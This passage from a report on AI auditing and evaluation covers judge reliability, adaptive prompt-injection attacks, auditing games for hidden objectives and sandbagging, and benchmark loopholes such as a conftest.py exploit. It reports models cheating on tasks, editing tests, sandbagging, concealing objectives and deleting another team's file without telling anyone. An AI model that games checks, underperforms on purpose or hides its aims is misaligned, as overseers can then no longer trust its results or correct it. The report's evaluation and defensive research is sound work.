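where w(s) is the share of conversations in which situation s occurs and r(s) is how often the model fails in it. An audit chooses the situations itself, so it can't measure w. It doesn't measure r well either if it tries each situation once. An auditor that tries 1,000 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 1%, will find about ten failures, and anyone who looked only at those ten responses would conclude that the ten prompts always fail.

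Transluce's *WeirdChat* catalogue, by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), deals with the second problem by separating search from measurement. Automated search found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers then drew many fresh responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appeared in 1% of responses, while others appeared consistently. Estimating failures per million users would also require knowing how often people write such prompts, which takes real usage data like the conversations Williams and colleagues replayed.

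Bloom's elicitation rate is an average of r over scenarios that a model generates, and the mix of scenarios depends on which model is used. When Gupta and colleagues had models generate questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. They advise citing a Bloom result together with its full configuration. Bloom can also send every target the same single message, which allows exact comparisons but prevents the auditor from adapting.

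### How far to trust the judge

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The figure is probably a little high, since it is the highest of 11 results on the same transcripts. The researchers had refined the judging instructions in response to these two models' mistakes, which may explain part of their lead.

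A high rank correlation does not guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points above people's ratings would put them in nearly the same order, but it would raise every 5 and 6 to the threshold of 7 or above. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores as groups. The judge and people agreed most on low and high scores. The few large disagreements, some over very technical transcripts, showed no common cause.

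Judges also differ in consistency. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it rated the same transcript five times, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Averaging repeated scores reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct errors that a judge makes every time.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small experiment with a Llama model that Owiredu-Ashley had trained to write attacks. The model tried to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to carry out five harmful tasks, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each model and task. The three target models also served as judges, and all three scored every response from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a score of 4 or more.

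Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, and all three judges gave each of those four a score of at least 4. The judges disagreed mostly over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which does not affect the count of successes. This agreement is mildly reassuring about clear cases, but the judges may make the same mistakes, and the experiment had no human ratings to check them against. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that safety training could make a judge less likely to examine harmful text and more likely to score it too low.

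A judge's false alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. If 10% of all transcripts contain a real failure, 91% of the flagged ones do. If only 0.1% of all transcripts contain one, 8% of the flagged ones do, and a person who reads them will mostly find false alarms.

Searching makes a judge's errors a bigger problem, because an auditor that maximises the judge's score will also find responses that the judge wrongly scores highly. In an early search by Chowdhury and colleagues for advice that encourages self-harm, the judge counted putting ice on the skin as harmful. To fix this, people labelled transcripts from the search, and a model revised the judge's instructions wherever the judge disagreed with the human labels. They repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human ones.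 The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under study, so its ratings of its own responses need particular care.

### Auditors that drift, refuse or repeat themselves

In preliminary runs of 30 turns, the attacking model in ADVERSA gradually stopped attacking. After about 15 turns it began to imitate the target model's friendly tone, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single attacks and thinks the growing record of polite replies shifted its behaviour away from that training. Counting those later turns as resisted attacks would make the target model look safer than it is.

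To stop the drift, Owiredu-Ashley limited conversations to ten turns and told the attacker never to compliment or imitate the target. There is no before-and-after measurement of either change. Since the drift had only appeared after about 15 turns, the shorter limit alone could explain its absence, and the instruction may have done nothing. The limit also prevents the test from finding failures that take longer than ten turns to develop.

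Auditors can also refuse their task. In early trials, GPT-4 declined about 85% of requests to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a separate attacker. That attacker still refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini. The paper describes this as three of Gemini's ten turns, but its reported average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations implies about 41. Evaluators should report an attacker's refusals separately from attacks that the target model resisted.

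Auditors often learn to rely on a single trick during training. Some that Li and colleagues trained learned mostly to write "repeat after me" followed by the desired response, which earns a high reward but reveals little about the target model. To get more varied prompts, they trained a series of auditors and penalised each for prompts that its predecessors would have written.

Prompt variety was measured by entropy, with higher values meaning more variety. In a test on ordinary web text, ordinary reinforcement learning cut entropy from 0.897 to 0.400, while the combined set of four auditors raised it to 1.432. The combined set's prompts were less effective on average than the single auditor's, but its best prompts were more effective. On harmful requests, the single auditor and the combined set both succeeded 98% of the time, so the added variety did not reduce success there.

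Repetition also makes a result look more precise than it is. One Bloom setting builds 50 conversations from ten scenarios, each in five versions. If scores for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the 50 conversations carry as much information as 50 / (1 + 4ρ) independent ones, or about 17 when ρ = 0.5.

### Unrealistic situations and weak auditors

When an auditor invents a whole company, the details may not fit together, and the target model may recognise the test and behave differently. Petri 2.0 has rewritten seed instructions and a new filter for implausible auditor messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

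Petri 3.0 also has a component, Dish, that leaves the auditor less to invent. It runs the target model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, in an isolated environment, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*. In a standard Petri audit, the auditor writes the target model's standing instructions and defines its tools. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that with Dish, the coding software supplies both, while the auditor still designs the scenario and leads the conversation. The results should therefore be closer to what the product would do in use, though they apply only to that product.

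A weak auditor can also make a target model look good. Brown and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts obey the rules of probability. For example, a model that gives event A a 50% chance, and B a 40% chance if A happens, should give a 20% chance to both happening. GPT-4o's average inconsistency score was 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 was the auditor, but only 0.33 with the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. A comparison between target models is therefore fair only if they face equally effective auditors.

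An auditor's specific strengths matter as well as its general ability. In Bloom's test of the peppy model, the altered and ordinary models scored only one point apart with GPT-5 as the auditor, compared with about six points apart with the other auditors. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating technical environments and Claude Opus 4.1 at drawing out behaviour in conversation. Using several auditors, as Petri 2.0 did, reduces dependence on any one model's strengths.

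Training an auditor against a particular target can make up for the auditor's small size. Li and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter auditor could learn to jailbreak the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompts from a larger auditor trained against that model also worked for 98% of harmful requests to Llama 3.3 70B, but for only 26% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 28% to GPT-4o. Claude and GPT-4o may have been more robust, or the auditor may have learned weaknesses specific to the Llama family.

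More information about the target model can also help. Brown and colleagues found that an auditor wrote harder legal questions when it could read the target model's reasoning, although this made no consistent difference for questions about common misconceptions or politeness. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an auditor that could also inspect a target model's internal workings. It used them to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. An outside evaluator who can only send messages to a commercial model may need a stronger auditor or many more attempts to find the same flaw.

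## How much a search for failures misses

When a search finds no failures, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor. Statistics can put an upper bound on how common failures are, but only in situations like those the evaluator tried. To see what a search misses, researchers compare it with a stronger one or run it on a model in which they have planted a flaw.

### What a clean result rules out

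Suppose a model fails in a share p of situations, and an evaluator tries n of them, chosen at random and independently. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

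Like Bloom's repeated scenarios, repeated runs of one task do not count as independent trials. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes 456 runs of an AI agent without a single violation of one rule. If the runs were independent, they would put the violation rate below 0.66%. But they covered only 114 tasks, and counting tasks instead raises the bound to 2.6%. The bound also applies only to violations of the rule as worded. Another rule required the agent to check usage before refuelling. The agent obeyed it in all 181 runs where it applied, but in one of them it checked and then refuelled contrary to what it had found.

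Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model fails either at rate p or at half that rate. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set of harmful requests, those odds fall by a factor of about 14 if p = 1%, but only 1.3 if p = 0.1%. For failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials do not halve the odds. Existing tests can therefore give good evidence about common failures, but rare and catastrophic ones need another kind of evidence.

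### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that future situations come from the same mix as those in the test. Jones and colleagues rely on a similar assumption in their forecasts, which work best if past queries resemble future ones. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker looks for the situations that a random sample is likely to miss.

Suppose one in 1,000 possible emails would make an email assistant leak its user's data. A test with 300 random emails has a 74% chance of finding nothing, and the resulting upper bound of 1% on the failure rate is correct. But an attacker who discovers one of the bad emails can send it to everyone who uses the assistant, and if it works every time, the failure rate among those messages is 100%.

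In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks succeeded at rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Most of the 12 defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

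| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that depend on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; attackers also bypassed the other |

One of the training-based defences let through 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed test but 96% of the adaptive attacks. Against a defence that depends on a secret, the search's success rate rose from 76% with no information about how the defence worked to 95% with full information.

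These rates do not predict how often a real attacker would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues chose the method they expected to work best against each defence and did not try to measure the resources an attack would require. But they showed that the original near-zero results were very weak evidence of safety. They argue that a defence can't be proven robust by a test that fails to break it.

They also compared automated search with people in an online competition. The search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the people succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people because it counts the collective success of more than 500 participants. Still, an evaluator who relied on the search alone would have missed almost a third of these failures.

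### What public competitions found

A public competition can recruit far more attackers than a research team can. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the organisers targeted.

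The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on close to 100% with ten.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round that was harder to win. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the model's final answer. In about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

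For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of ways to succeed. This does not show how many different weaknesses remained, since participants could reuse an attack that had worked. The organisers made attacks easier than they would be in practice by showing participants the earlier conversation and the exact action to aim for. But participants could not respond to the model's answer and escalate over several turns, as a real attacker might.

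Attacks that broke the strongest model often worked on weaker ones, but attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. Those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator who tests a robust model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore find few or no failures, but that is only weak evidence that the model resists attacks.

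Gray Swan had held six of these rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and later added a public contest against the agent software that companies run in production.

### The same model against a stronger attacker

By autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those tests replayed existing attacks without adapting them to the new models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adaptive attacker would do better.

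Their attacker consists of 16 copies of a model that work in eight teams, share notes and see one another's best attempts. Together they can make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the target model takes a specified action that has nothing to do with the user's request. These are the results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the target:

| Model running the attack | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt |
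|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% for each |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

(A separate analysis by Kurakin and colleagues gives 99.1% instead of 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.)

An evaluator with only a weaker attacker would have seen about 15,000 attempts without a success. Treating these as independent would give a failure rate below 0.02%. A more careful evaluator would count the 100 scenarios instead and conclude that the attacker could break fewer than about 3% of such scenarios. Both bounds apply only to the weaker attacker, and the stronger one broke 13% of the scenarios with the same number of attempts.

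Attackers also improve by learning from earlier successes. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash without a record of what had worked before, Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios. When Argon could add each successful approach to a shared collection and use it in later scenarios, Flash resisted in only 5%.

Kurakin and colleagues obtained these figures with the protections outside the model switched off, so the figures do not describe Google's finished products. The specified actions were also not necessarily harmful, and a model might have refused a dangerous one. In a smaller test with those protections on, a version of their attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, while a published attack succeeded in 2.

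### Reporting the searcher and the budget

A search that finds no failures is more useful if the evaluator also reports who searched and how much they spent. FAR.AI, a research organisation, does this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak (one that works reliably across many harmful requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The estimated cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four it tested.

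The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures expert effort instead. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much effort to break as the other, though the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Both measures show differences between models that a pass-or-fail result would hide. But a large number of attempts does not make up for a lack of skill. Willison (2026) notes that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

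Kaur gives a way to calculate how much a failed search lowers the odds that a model is unsafe. If the searcher would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed search divides those odds by nine. If the searcher would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, it divides them by only 1.5. To estimate these rates, evaluators need models they already know to be unsafe or safe.

### Auditing games and AuditBench

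In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective. They questioned the model, searched its training data and used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data or the model's internals, did not find it.

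An AI auditor can start each game afresh, whereas people can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an auditor with similar tools solved this game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many auditors. The researchers had also used the game to develop the auditor, which may have inflated both figures. Another of their auditors found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review its many suspicious transcripts. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

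Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test from a Llama model. They trained the model to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

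| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Discovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
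| Adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper writes many varied prompts and gives the auditor the answers to all of them. Without the helper, the auditor often used the same techniques poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never tried it.

Some tools made the auditor worse by distracting it. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target model only about a third as often as with chat alone. In other runs, it misread the evidence. For example, Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the auditor mistook this for a tendency to please the user.

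The training method affected the auditor's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the kind of model that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of flaws, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the probability falls only to 8%. Assuming no false alarms is optimistic, because AuditBench's auditor always submits ten guesses. AuditBench also contains no sound models, so its discovery rates do not show how often the auditor would accuse one.

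*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sound models from ones that sandbag, or hide an ability by underperforming on a test. One team trained two of five models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones.

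In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the sound ones too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Auditors do much better when the model does not hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably reveal a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. But with only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at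 95% confidence, and the result does not extend to a model that conceals its aims.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes. An automated auditor compared each model's internal activity before and after that training, and could often tell what the training had been for, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concludes that the traces left by this narrow training are artificially strong. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and aims, which should leave weaker and more scattered traces.

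The objection is strongest for tools that compare a model with an earlier version of itself. An auditor looking for a natural flaw may have no version without the flaw to compare against. AuditBench's interpretability tools do not make this comparison, and they did worse than the best prompt-only methods. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training, and expresses optimism that harder, more realistic planted flaws can be useful for testing auditors.

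Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. They vary the training because nobody knows which method best imitates a flaw in a future frontier model. This guards against trusting a tool that works on only one kind of planted flaw, but it doesn't show that any of the kinds resembles a natural flaw.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have noticed. A model that learned to underperform by accident might reveal this in its written reasoning, but the retraining that worked so well on the planted version might also be less effective on it.

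Auditors also miss some kinds of flaws more often than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted racial, gender and age biases in medical models. Auditors found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. When they could only question the models, their success correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

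For these reasons, a 58% discovery rate on planted flaws does not mean that an audit misses 42% of natural ones. If auditors miss most of the flaws planted in a certain way, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence against natural flaws that are equally well hidden. A high discovery rate is harder to interpret, because natural flaws may be better hidden than the planted ones.

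## Finding and closing loopholes in the scoring

An adversarial search can target the scorer instead of the model. The evaluator looks for ways to pass without doing the task, hoping to close these loopholes before a tested model uses them. Models already find them on their own, sometimes so often that the evaluator can't interpret the result.

### How a model passes without doing the task

In one Django task from SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair a login function. The scorer puts the model's changes into a container (an isolated environment on a computer), restores the official test files in case the model edited them, runs the tests, and reads the results. But it keeps any other file the model created.

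*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* explains why this is a mistake. The testing software automatically loads a settings file named conftest.py if one exists, and code in that file can change every result to "passed". With a nine-line conftest.py, a model can pass the task without fixing the faulty login function or seeing the hidden tests. This works because the scorer relies on a report from an environment that the model could change.

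Other loopholes have inflated published scores. The developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers, worth about 20 points, from the projects' history.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a reliable figure because the model cheated too often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

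The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task six times, passing twice honestly, passing twice by cheating and failing twice. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if the evaluator excludes them, and 67% if they count as successes. The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, which none of these rates measures. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly in those attempts. Excluding those attempts assumes that it would have done as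 well in them as in the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when honest work is going badly. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, its developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

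### How often models cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures cheating on multi-step tasks that a model can solve honestly but that also have shortcuts. One task asks the model to search a 50 MB log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data that the instructions did not mention, and copied the answer in two steps. The grader checks the answer and the method separately, so it counted this attempt as both correct and cheating.

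Across 13 models, cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, cheated in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples to imitate. The difference in cheating rates fits with models learning to game scores during reinforcement learning, although the two models' later training may also have differed in other ways.

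Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve honestly, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%. The two Claude increases are too small to be significant on their own, but all 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. This complicates evaluation, because evaluators need harder tasks to tell frontier models apart.

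These rates are lower bounds because the fixed rules used to identify cheating may miss new methods. Thaman read 50 unflagged attempts and found no cheating. But with a sample this small, up to 5.8% of unflagged attempts could still involve cheating, which is higher than the flagged rate for eight of the 13 models.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this problem by making an honest pass impossible. They change the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so any pass is proof of cheating. In one task, the correct count is 2, but the changed test requires 3. The model can read the tests, and its instructions tell it to stop and explain if a test is wrong. To check the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any changed test that the code could pass with the original fix or with no fix at all.

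GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one value in the tests had been changed, and on 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, single-file LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value. Some models edited the tests although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the tested inputs, or redefined the comparison so that any two values counted as equal. The setting is artificial, but some ordinary benchmark tasks are similar. For example, some tests in SWE-bench Verified require something the instructions never mention.

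The wording of the instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only from more than 85% to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions and the kind of task as well as the model, much as an ordinary score depends on the harness.

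The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, a model that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

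| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are probably real, but the small ones mean little with only 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the model cheated one time in five. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't check how it distinguished cheating from clumsiness. The low rates for OpenAI's new models are encouraging after METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two tests differ too much to show that OpenAI has solved the problem.

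Misbehaviour during an evaluation can also do harm outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was evaluating with reduced safeguards had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Auditing a benchmark with BenchJack

BenchJack, the tool that *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* presents, searches a benchmark for loopholes before anyone runs a model on it. It directs a coding agent, here Claude Code, through several stages:

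1. In the survey, the agent reads the benchmark's code. It locates the tasks, the scoring functions and every point at which a model's output reaches the scorer.
2. In the flaw scan, it checks the code for eight classes of flaw and records where each one is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
3. It then writes an exploit, a program that tries to earn the highest possible score without solving anything. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested model.
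4. A second coding agent reads the exploit and the list of flaws, and patches the benchmark.
5. BenchJack audits the patched version from the start. The cycle ends when no exploit works or when the remaining flaws require a redesign.

The researchers derived the eight classes from past cases of reward hacking. Their checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers suggests remedies for each:

| Flaw | Example | Remedy |
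|---|---|---|
| The model and the scorer share an environment | SWE-bench Verified loads a settings file that the model added | Run the scorer outside the model's environment |
| The answers are within reach | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers | Keep answers out of files the model can read |
| The scorer runs the model's output as code | AgentBench treats some answers as Python commands | Read the output only as data |
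| The answer can influence an AI judge | A WebArena answer can contain instructions to the judge | Separate the answer from the judge's instructions and add rule-based checks |
| Text matching is too loose | A WebArena answer that lists every number from 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" matches many correct answers | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps | In MLE-bench, a submission that makes the scorer crash does not count as a failure | Submit empty answers and check that they score zero |
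| The scorer trusts results that the model can write | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the model can create in advance | Protect the scoring files and check them before use |
| The model has unnecessary permissions | One AgentBench environment gives access to controls on the host computer | Allow only what the task requires |

BenchJack audited ten benchmarks containing about 8,600 tasks and produced working exploits for all ten. On nine, the exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. These nine included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The score on AgentBench was below 90% because it combines several kinds of task and no single exploit worked on all of them.

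The tool also reported 219 distinct flaws. That count is less certain than the exploit results, because a reported flaw may be harmless, while anyone can run an exploit and see the score. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected every task.

One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the patched versions. The share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, SWE-Bench Pro, WebArena and OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. After up to three rounds of patches, that share was below 10% on all four, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These four tended to isolate the model from the scorer, score by fixed rules and accept output only in a strict format.

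SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching. When the scorer runs in an environment that the model controls, the model can usually get around patches made there. Fixing such a benchmark requires moving the scorer out of that environment. Even the two zeros show only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a stronger attacker might find one.

### Repairing a scorer without rejecting honest work

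An exploit proves that a benchmark can fail, but a tested model might not find it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models find such flaws, using 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections. They asked three frontier models to find shortcuts but showed them only the task description, not the scorer's code. The models passed 4,848 times, and an AI judge classed 75% of those passes as hacks. At least one hack worked on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked 49 of the 323 by hand and found no false alarms.

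On Terminal-Bench 2.0, models hacked 13 of 89 tasks (15%), while BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench version it audited, probably mostly because BenchJack reads the scoring code. The 15% is closer to what a model might find during a single evaluation, although these models were told to look for shortcuts.

A single task often has several loopholes. One task asks the model to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the scorer checks this by running a standard program that lists them. Some models replaced that program with a script that prints the three expected lines. Others installed empty packages under the right names, or started a dummy process that looked like the real display software. Closing one loophole leaves the others open, so fixing the task takes several rounds.

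Zhong, Segal and colleagues automate those rounds with three models in different roles:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. It can read the scorer's code, so it can find flaws that a model without access would miss.
2. The fixer studies a successful hack and changes the scorer to block it. If it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it changes nothing.
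3. The solver tries to do the task honestly under the new scorer. If it passes, the change stays. If not, the loop undoes the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. Fixes to shared scoring code for one task can also apply to other tasks, which saves repeated work.

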